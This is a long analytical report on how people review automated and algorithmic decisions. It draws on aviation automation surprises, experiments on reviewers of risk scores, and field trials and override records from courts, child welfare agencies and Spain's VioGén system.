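Small surprises are much more common than these accidents. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed a questionnaire completed by 200 Dutch airline pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" In an earlier analysis of the same survey, *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, which implies roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

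In 90% of these events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state. Only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Dekker estimated that a surprise serious enough to report would happen to each pilot about once every three years.

Pilots said they had noticed 89% of the surprises themselves. An alerting system had caught 7%, and a colleague 5%. The survey could not measure what share of errors pilots detect, because it asked about the last time they were surprised, which leaves out errors they never noticed and favours those they noticed before anybody else did. The pilots were also volunteers relying on memory, which De Boer and Dekker acknowledge may have biased the results.

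Of the 180 pilots who described an event, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a large loss of trust. But in Manzey and colleagues' capsule experiment, students' trust fell sharply after one early failure. De Boer and Dekker take the pilots' answers as evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency, which predicts such a fall. Experience could also explain the difference, because a pilot with 7,500 flying hours, the median in the survey, already expects the automation to behave oddly at times, while a student who has used an aid for an hour learns a lot from its first mistake.

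Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, in 63% of events. Only 12% blamed too much trust or complacency. De Boer and Dekker doubt that so many systems malfunctioned, because aircraft have to meet strict certification standards. They think that the pilots more often misunderstood what the system was designed to do. They may be right, but the survey included no check of what had happened in these cases. If managers at a benefits agency reason similarly, assuming that the software is reliable and treating each complaint about it as a misunderstanding, they will also dismiss the complaints that are correct.

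### Rescues that nobody recorded

An accident report can trace a complete sequence of causes, from a blocked tube to a pilot's last movement of the stick, but it cannot show how often other pilots handled the same fault safely, because a successful recovery may leave little or no record.

The BEA looked for events similar to the one on flight 447 and found 17. The crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the airspeed procedure. Many noticed the stall warning but thought it was inconsistent with what else they could see. None of these flights crashed, although most of the crews did not do what was expected of them in the safety model. Studying flight 447 alone would therefore make pilots seem incapable of handling the failure, while counting only outcomes would suggest that they handled it well.

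Air France's pilots filed safety reports on nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009. After the accident, the airline searched its recorded flight data and found six more, bringing the known total to 15. The captains had written maintenance reports on these six, but described the typical symptoms only partly or not at all.

The successful outcomes also reassured the airline. In autumn 2008 Air France interviewed most of the pilots who had reported an incident and concluded there was no immediate danger. It pressed Airbus for a technical solution, and in April 2009 decided to replace the probes across its long-haul Airbus fleet. The first new probes arrived six days before the crash, too late for this aircraft. The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had all relied on the written procedure to control the risk, and had not noticed that crews repeatedly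 failed to use it.

Similarly, on the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain used the cut-out switches, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings but not the shaking column or the use of the switches. The next crew took off without knowing that their colleagues had needed the override or that it had worked. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) lists poor documentation of earlier problems among the causes of the crash.

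Benefits offices can lose the same information. A Swedish caseworker who corrects a jobseeker's details and reruns the tool may get the right recommendation and accept it. The agency could count this as agreement in its statistics. If 50 caseworkers correct the same kind of error every week, the override rate may stay low while the fault goes unrepaired.

More reports do not solve this by themselves. France's aviation authority received around 7,000 safety reports from Air France alone, and the BEA found that their number and varying seriousness made it hard to pick out the important ones. An agency needs a record of what the reviewer changed and why, sortable by type of fault.

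### Seconds and working days

Some of what happened in these cockpits happened because the pilots had so little time. A startled caseworker can leave the desk, reread the file and ask a colleague. A wrong recommendation doesn't become harder to reverse with every second, and reversing it takes no physical strength. Practice in responding to surprises is therefore much less important in an office, except where the software gives staff only a short time to veto a decision.

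Other lessons don't depend on speed. Even with more time, the Lion Air pilots would have been at a disadvantage because their manual left out the system they were fighting. Reviewers need to know which automated steps come before the output they see, and whether any of those steps has reported a problem. At Milford Haven, the operators failed to correct a false belief about one valve in five hours because their main source of information was the control system, which was wrong. More time with the file would not help a caseworker spot an outdated income record either.

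The Ethiopian crash is also relevant to how agencies design overrides. A button that cancels a suspension should restore the missed payments as well as stop further losses. It should not disable other tools the reviewer needs, such as by locking the file until a technical team examines it. Agencies can test this before launch by having staff reverse a wrong decision from start to finish and checking what the claimant receives.

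## Experiments with people who review algorithmic advice

Staff in courts and welfare offices often review predictions about people, which can't be checked at the time of the review, unlike the diagnoses in most simulator experiments. In surveys and online experiments on this kind of review, researchers control the advice, so they can make it biased or make it conflict with other evidence. In field trials, an agency shows staff the software's advice in randomly selected cases and hides it in the rest, so any difference in decisions greater than chance would produce must come from seeing the advice.

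### Early experiments with risk scores

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed laypeople the details of criminal arrests and asked them to predict who would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants followed the score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022). Reviewers who behave like this can widen a racial gap even if the score is fair, because they mostly override low scores for black defendants and high scores for white ones.

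In a similar experiment the same year, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants did not significantly change their predictions after seeing the algorithm's, even when they had feedback about its high accuracy or an incentive to answer correctly.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that these experiments compared algorithmic advice only with no advice, when people might respond the same way to any number that seems to come from an expert. Participants also had no other evidence that contradicted the score, so the experiments could not show whether people ignore warning signs.

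### When advice matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed three experiments to fill these gaps. They took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, a US teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school and decided which of three new teachers would not have her contract renewed. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens were plausible participants.

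A short table showed each teacher's written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had, but both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed written evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had a bad one, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

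| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens showed no sign of deferring more to an algorithm than to human experts, and the two samples together were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants.

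The task did not establish that the score was wrong, and a participant who believed the 95% figure had good reason to follow it, so the result does not show that about 90% of reviewers catch a bad score. The evidence against the score was also in the same table, whereas a caseworker usually has to look for it. Automation bias, in the sense of failing to look for contrary evidence, could therefore hardly show up here.

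The later two experiments also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a Dutch one. Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% against the one with the Dutch name. This difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). It came mostly from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, for whom the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% for those who thought an algorithm had. This contrast could be due to chance, but the experiment does not support the worry that an algorithm makes people more willing to act on prejudice.

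Among 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, the effect was reversed, with 5.0% following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% against the Dutch one. The survey went out weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk and had wrongly accused families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials wary of both algorithms and discrimination. Their data fit this explanation, because the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms showed no significant difference between the two kinds of advice. But the study did not randomise exposure to the scandal. Surveys of this kind also often miss discrimination, partly because participants want to look unprejudiced.

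### Reviewing a discriminatory recommendation

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals follow a biased tool even when they know it is biased. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

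The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade. This made the output much more transparent than the Swedish caseworkers' category.

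Participants did not correct the generic AI's bias. Without AI advice, they tended to choose women over comparable men. This preference disappeared when the fair AI advised them and reversed when the generic AI did. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

Participants did not follow either AI closely. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always agreeing with the AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who didn't. But the 477 people with the generic AI made about 5,700 choices in total, and across that many choices its small influence was enough to put women at a disadvantage overall. An agency that looked only at the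 override rate would see staff often disagreeing with the software, and might wrongly assume that they were correcting its bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of candidate they preferred. That is probably true, but participants' preferences influenced their choices just as much without an AI, so the experiment doesn't show that either AI gave people an excuse to act on prejudice.

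In the hiring task, the fair AI also predicted performance less accurately than the generic one (85% against 91%), though the researchers had no separate data to test them on. Participants who discounted the effect of gender on the generic AI's predictions could therefore expect to lose money, so the result may reflect what they wanted as much as what they noticed.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by the Centre's EU Policy Lab, reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". This finding comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, a small sample for such a broad claim. The experiment itself did not directly ask anyone to rank company interest against fairness. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted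 better guidance on when to override, which suggests that a bare right to disagree left them unsure what to do.

### Judges and a pretrial risk score

Field trials involve real decisions, but researchers don't plant errors in them. Several have tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person without a deposit or take a stricter step, usually cash bail.

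In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case in the trial and randomised whether the judge saw it. Assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), reported little overall effect on decisions, with hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men the PSA rated as risky. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later analysed 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025).

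Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial of the same instrument in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The Utah judges decided from files, without a hearing. They read the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and any criminal records they chose to look up. The table gives the share of all cases in which judges agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

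| Judge's decision compared with the PSA's recommendation | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

The Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient than the PSA when the two disagreed, while the Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA. Yet seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by about six percentage points in both places.

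The columns with the PSA hidden show that an override rate by itself reveals little about how vigorously a judge reviews advice. The Wisconsin judge departed from the PSA's recommendations in 24.5% of cases when the PSA was shown and in 30.1% when it was hidden. On balance, showing the PSA changed about one decision in 18, and most of the apparent overrides were decisions the judge would have made anyway.

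To find out whether these changes made the judge more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with the selective labels problem, since nobody learns how a person required to post bail would have behaved after an unconditional release. Randomisation helps because both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well if released unconditionally. Court records show which of them were released and did behave well. The rest faced bail unnecessarily. If showing the PSA raises the share who were released and behaved well by one percentage point, it must lower the share who faced unnecessary bail by one point, so the researchers can measure that change without identifying the people affected.

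They found no significant change in unnecessary bail or in releases that went wrong. In a 2024 preprint of the same paper, they also checked whether the judge correctly overrode the PSA when it recommended bail, and again found no clear improvement.

The judge did seem to do better than the PSA would have alone. The PSA decided no cases alone in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its errors, but every value in that range implied more unnecessary bail than the judge ordered. For violent crime, the judge did better unless missing a violent offence is more than about three times as bad as requiring bail unnecessarily. Many people would say that it is, and beyond that point the data don't show whether the judge or the PSA did better.

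Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide on bail. The model would have required more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, and the prompt contained only 12 characteristics of each person. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what a newer model could do with a full case file. The judge never saw the model's answers, so the comparison also did not test review.

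The Utah rearrest rates don't show which overrides were right. When judges saw a PSA that recommended release, 14.8% of the people they required to post bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 11.8% of those they released. The judges may have picked out riskier people, and bail may also have prevented some crimes among those required to post it. Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score is the wrong standard because it predicts what happens without bail, not whether bail would help. Some people would be rearrested either way, and for others bail might make a rearrest more likely. A judge who overrides the score for such a person may have made a good decision, even though an ordinary accuracy test would count it as a mistake.

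Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and machine* that, across the wider literature on courts, AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection teams in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a more encouraging result from a child protection trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each decision and investigate about 30% of reports. For 17 months from November 2020, a tool scored the likelihood that a child would enter foster care within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. The researchers randomised by household whether the teams could see the score, and a family kept the same assignment if it was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

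The workers knew what the tool predicted and what kinds of records it used, but they got no explanation of why a particular child scored high or low. They also knew that the tool did not use the new allegation, which they had just heard read aloud. They were free to ignore the score, and their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills followed the children through state hospital records. An index of visits associated with abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available to the teams (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13 (p = 0.068). The share of children with the most extreme harm fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. The results are promising but not conclusive, because the researchers had preregistered the separate hospital measures but not the index or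 the measure of extreme harm.

The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by obeying the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring children. Investigators, who normally did not know the scores, found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often, and the benefit was concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

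Their data also provide rare evidence on whether overrides were sound. The tool made no formal recommendation, but not investigating a child with the top score of 20 is close to an override. Uninvestigated children with that score later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above it when they could. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

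It is harder to establish whether the workers added anything to the algorithm. State law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the score, so the researchers could not leave any cases to the algorithm alone. Instead, they estimated how it would have performed alone, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the tool did better than this estimate, but the difference could have been due to chance. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than the estimate supports.

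The case for human discretion is stronger on fairness. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. But the tool also seems to have reduced a racial disparity in the workers' decisions. Black children with low scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children when workers didn't have the tool, and the rates were similar when they did. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

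Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a similar tool in another agency, but COVID disrupted their trial and it could not detect effects on children.

All these field trials added software to a human decision. An agency that already relies on software and wants to add a reviewer needs to compare the software alone with the software plus a person. The Wisconsin and Colorado trials provide only estimates for that comparison, because the software did not decide any cases in either trial.

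### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that some reviewers know facts the software lacks. Grimon and Mills connect their result to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people and AI are more likely to do better together when the people have more expertise in the task than the algorithm and know where their advantage lies. The Colorado teams fit this description well, because they had the allegation and knew that the tool didn't have it. The hiring and lending professionals had no advantage of this kind over the generic AI, which used every characteristic they could see. When they overrode it, they were mostly weighing the same facts differently, and their overrides cost them money.

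For a person and software together to beat either one alone, it is not enough for the person to have extra facts. The software also has to give the person useful information. The Wisconsin judge could learn things at the hearing that the PSA did not use, and apparently made better decisions than the PSA, but did not improve by seeing it. The PSA summarises eight items of criminal history plus age, which an experienced judge may be able to take in without help. The Colorado tool condensed several hundred pieces of information that a team would have struggled to look up in a few minutes. This explanation is a guess, since the trials also differed in many other ways. For example, hundreds of social workers used the Colorado tool, while the Wisconsin trial evaluated one judge.

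The amount of professional experience seems to matter less than its relevance to the task. Nearly half of the hiring and lending professionals had worked in their field for more than five years, but that experience probably taught them little about the task, which was to estimate how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes.

It is less clear how much feedback helps. The professionals complained that nobody told them how they or the AI had done, and Manzey and colleagues' students became much more careful after one early failure. But in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, feedback about the algorithm's accuracy made no significant difference. The benefit in Colorado was also about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, so there is no sign that the teams were learning as they went. Workers who bring separate facts to a decision may not need feedback on every case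 to use a score well, but they would still need it to notice that the score had become unreliable.

High stakes don't consistently push people in one direction either. A judge may face criticism if someone they release commits a crime, while few people notice unnecessary bail. That could explain why the Utah judges were so much harsher than the PSA, but the Wisconsin judge presumably faced similar pressure and was more lenient than the PSA. Survey participants risk nothing by overriding a score, and the Dutch ones did so about nine times in ten. Officials who might have to defend an override to a manager could behave quite differently.

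Green concluded in 2022 that "the vast majority of research" suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies expect of them. The Colorado trial is a good reason not to extend this claim to every use of algorithmic advice, but it doesn't refute it, because the teams there had to make good use of an informative tool, not discover that it was broken. The wider group of trials has the same gap, since they compare advice with no advice and never give officials a tool that has developed a fault. None of them tested officials reviewing the output of a language model, which can include fluent reasons for a wrong answer as well as a right one.

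## Override records from government systems

Agencies that use automated tools every day hold records of thousands of decisions made by staff with real caseloads and managers. Those records show how often staff override the software, but seldom whether they were right to. Police in Spain, for instance, keep about 95% of the scores that their software gives to women who report violence by a partner. This could be because officers check the scores carefully and find that they are nearly always right, or because officers usually accept them without question.

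### Outcomes that nobody observes

Court records can't show whether a judge was right to detain a defendant whom software recommended releasing before trial, because people in jail can't miss court or commit a crime. This is a simple case of the selective labels problem. If the software recommends releasing 100 defendants and the judge detains 12 of them, the records look the same whether all 12 would have missed court or committed a crime, or none would have.

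When a judge releases someone whom the software would have detained, the court finds out what that person does next. It therefore sees the lenient overrides that go wrong but not the harsh ones, because it can't know what a detained person would have done if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what share of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did worse than the algorithm that advised them. The share ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants were assumed to misbehave if released.

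In other services, the decision can change the outcome as well as hide it. A woman with a high risk score gets police patrols, which may prevent the predicted attack. A child can enter foster care only if the agency gets involved, so an investigation makes that outcome more likely. An agency will therefore misjudge its software and its staff if it only compares scores with later events.

Officers can check a facial recognition match by stopping the person and confirming their identity. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London in 2018 and 2019. The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26, but lost four of those 26 people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, only eight had been matched correctly, so the officers had overestimated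 the software's accuracy. Nobody stopped the 16 people whose matches the officers rejected, so the detection rate is unknown here too.

### Low override rates in Spain

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner. After interviewing her and gathering other evidence, an officer answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software then assigns a risk level. Women at higher levels may get patrols near their home, a place in a shelter or monitoring of the man's movements, while those at lower levels mainly get follow-up calls.

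Before 2025, the rules let officers raise the level but not lower it. They changed roughly 5% of scores, all upward, and the other 95% include any that an officer thought too high. Such a rule makes sense if missing a dangerous case is much worse than protecting someone who didn't need it. It also makes the override rate a poor measure of how often officers disagree with the software.

The 95% figure may be old. Officials gave it to the New York Times for an investigation that The Star republished in 2024. But Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) had already quoted it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and the ministry has revised the system since then. The officials may have had newer data or repeated the earlier count. The audit also restates the figure as 95% of *officers* choosing not to alter the score, which is a different claim, because even if 95% of scores stand,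 most officers could still change one occasionally.

The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed after an assessment since 2007, and the ministry refused to disclose the scores for that whole group.

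That share is disturbing, but the scores may still have been useful. About 83% of the women in active cases had low ratings, compared with 56% of those killed. Women with higher ratings were therefore nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though they were entitled to more protection. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years. The ministry also objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

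Officers have difficulty identifying the few women in extreme danger among the many with low scores. According to the ministry, about 14% of women rated at low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those rated negligible. An attack on a woman rated "low" doesn't necessarily mean the rating was wrong, since low risk still means some risk. To identify the women in extreme danger, an officer would need information that the software missed, but often has no separate source for it. If a frightened woman leaves something out of the interview, neither the officer nor the software has it.

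A second reviewer may not help if they rely on the same score. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day, with a swollen black eye, she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to properly assess the danger and protect her.

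In January 2025, Spain's Interior Ministry set out a new protocol for the system, now called VioGén 2, in *Instrucción 1/2025*. The software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Some women will also get personalised protection plans. The ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) lists the four remaining levels as low, medium, high and extreme. Removing the bottom level raises the minimum response for every woman who would have been placed in it, without relying on an officer to notice each mistake. The change does not help a woman whom the software rates "low" when she is in extreme danger.

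Other systems besides VioGén also have low override rates. Catalonia's prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and according to Spanish press reports from 2021, staff changed about 3% of its ratings. Polish employment counsellors changed fewer than 1% of their software's profiles. The selective labels problem is severe in a prison, because a prisoner kept inside because of a high rating cannot show that the rating was wrong.

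### A software fault in Allegheny County

A fault left staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with a broken tool, a situation none of the field trials created. Since August 2016, hotline staff have used software to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The software draws on hundreds of items in county records. Its first version estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care or be the subject of another report, and showed staff the highest score for any child in the family, from 1 to 20. A foster care score of 18 or more marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could skip only if a supervisor agreed.

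For well over a year, the software miscalculated some of its inputs because its live database queries wrongly returned zeros, for example for counts of past events in a family's history. The scores on screen were often right or nearly right, but some were far off, usually too low. The researchers who studied the fault had both the scores that staff saw and the scores that the software should have shown, so they could compare decisions with a known error, a comparison that is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

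*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff often departed from scores that were wrong. The study excluded cases that the law required the county to investigate, such as reports of sexual abuse, because staff had no choice about those.

| What staff saw | Correct score | Share of cases that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
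| Score of 11 to 15 | Same as shown, or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low to justify the label | 57% |

Staff did best when the score was too low. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated about the same share whatever number the screen showed, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low. Later events support those decisions. When investigators visited families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services to more than half of those whose score was too low, against 15% of the others. (Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families that staff left alone.)

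Results were weaker when the score was too high. Staff rejected 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels, a respectable rate given that each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. But they also rejected 34% of all "mandatory" labels, so they weren't distinguishing very sharply between right and wrong ones.

Let *w* be the share of "mandatory" labels that were wrong. Wrong labels that staff rejected made up 0.43*w* of all "mandatory" labels, and correct labels that they rejected made up 0.34 − 0.43*w*. Staff therefore rejected more wrong labels than correct ones only if *w* was above about 40%. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so *w* was probably lower, and staff probably rejected more correct labels than wrong ones.

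However, this measure is too strict. The correct score was only a prediction, and the county never expected staff to follow it every time. A family might score 19 because of its history even though an investigator had visited the week before and found nothing wrong. Leaving that family alone would count as a false override under this measure, though it could be a sensible decision.

### What the hotline staff had to go on

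Staff saw only a score, with no explanation and none of the inputs behind it. But they also had the information from the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, where it was still correct. They normally gathered this information before running the software. If the records contained a long history of neglect and the software gave a score of 6, they had good reason to trust the records.

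According to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, screeners were unaware throughout that the software was broken. They made up for the fault one family at a time, much as they would for an ordinary bad prediction. Someone who ignored the score and relied on the file would have produced a similar pattern, but the staff did pay some attention to the score. After the county introduced the tool, they investigated 71% of families whose correct score met the mandatory threshold, up from 58% of comparable families before.

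De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that experience might have helped, because many of the staff had learned to read the records before the software existed. If so, the protection would disappear as those people left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 long-serving screeners with 16 who had started after the tool arrived and 49 temporary workers. In cases without a "mandatory" label, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct, after adjusting for other features of the case.

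This suggests that access to correct records mattered more than experience, which is encouraging for agencies with high staff turnover. It isn't conclusive, because the newer screeners worked alongside experienced colleagues and supervisors, who may have passed on their habits. The newer permanent staff also followed the score slightly more closely in general. Each extra point raised their likelihood of investigating by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the long-serving staff.

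None of the three groups did much to correct scores that were too high. In cases without a "mandatory" label, an inflated score made no significant difference compared with a correct one. Cheng and Chouldechova think staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. Inflated scores may also be harder to spot. A worrying record is obvious evidence against a low score, but an unremarkable record doesn't prove a high score is wrong, since the score might reflect something else.

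De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff might have discovered the fault if the screen had listed the inputs, because they would have seen zeros where the records showed several earlier reports. But staff might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The study can't show whether listing the inputs would have helped, because all staff saw the same display.

Published override rates differ even for this one label. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff rejected 34% of "mandatory" labels, and Cheng and Chouldechova's imply 37%. A third study reports 21%, but it counted children instead of families, covered a different period, and used corrected scores for much of its analysis. An agency comparing its own rate with another's would first have to check what each rate counts.

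### Racial gaps and accuracy

The third study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), examines what would have happened if the Allegheny software had decided alone. It assumes that every child with a score of 15 or more would have been investigated, and it uses the correct scores to avoid the effects of the fault.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
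|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Software alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Staff narrowed the software's racial gap by more than half. The cutoff of 15 makes the software look worse than most other cutoffs would, but the staff's gap was smaller at every cutoff the researchers tried. The gap fell slightly, from 11.3 to 9 points, after the county introduced the tool, but that could have other causes, because the county introduced it everywhere at once and changed other policies around the same time.

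The software's hypothetical decisions were correct 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the staff's decisions. A decision to investigate counted as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the family again within two months. A decision not to investigate counted as correct if neither happened. The software had learned to predict similar outcomes, which gives it an advantage. Staff told the researchers that they were looking for more immediate dangers, such as a child with no food at home, and that a second report might come from a vengeful ex-partner. Investigations can themselves lead to foster care, so even the 51.0% figure is uncertain.

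Whether a smaller gap is better depends on why Black families score higher. If neighbours and professionals report them more readily, staff were right to discount part of the score. But if some of the difference reflects greater danger to the children, staff may have left some of them without help. The study can't separate the two explanations.

Discretion doesn't always narrow racial gaps. Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so defendants elsewhere benefited less from them.

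### Judges who override often

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions and made release without a cash payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for those defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by only four, from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which presents research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. The median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

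That override rate is more than ten times the Spanish one, but it is no better a measure of the quality of review. The Kentucky judges may have known something about these defendants, or they may have preferred cash bail regardless of risk. Because most of their overrides were harsh, the court's records can't show which explanation is right.

Recommendations can affect judges' decisions even when judges often reject them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. One plausible reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation can point to it if the defendant later commits a crime.

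Angelova and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether frequent overrides improve decisions. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

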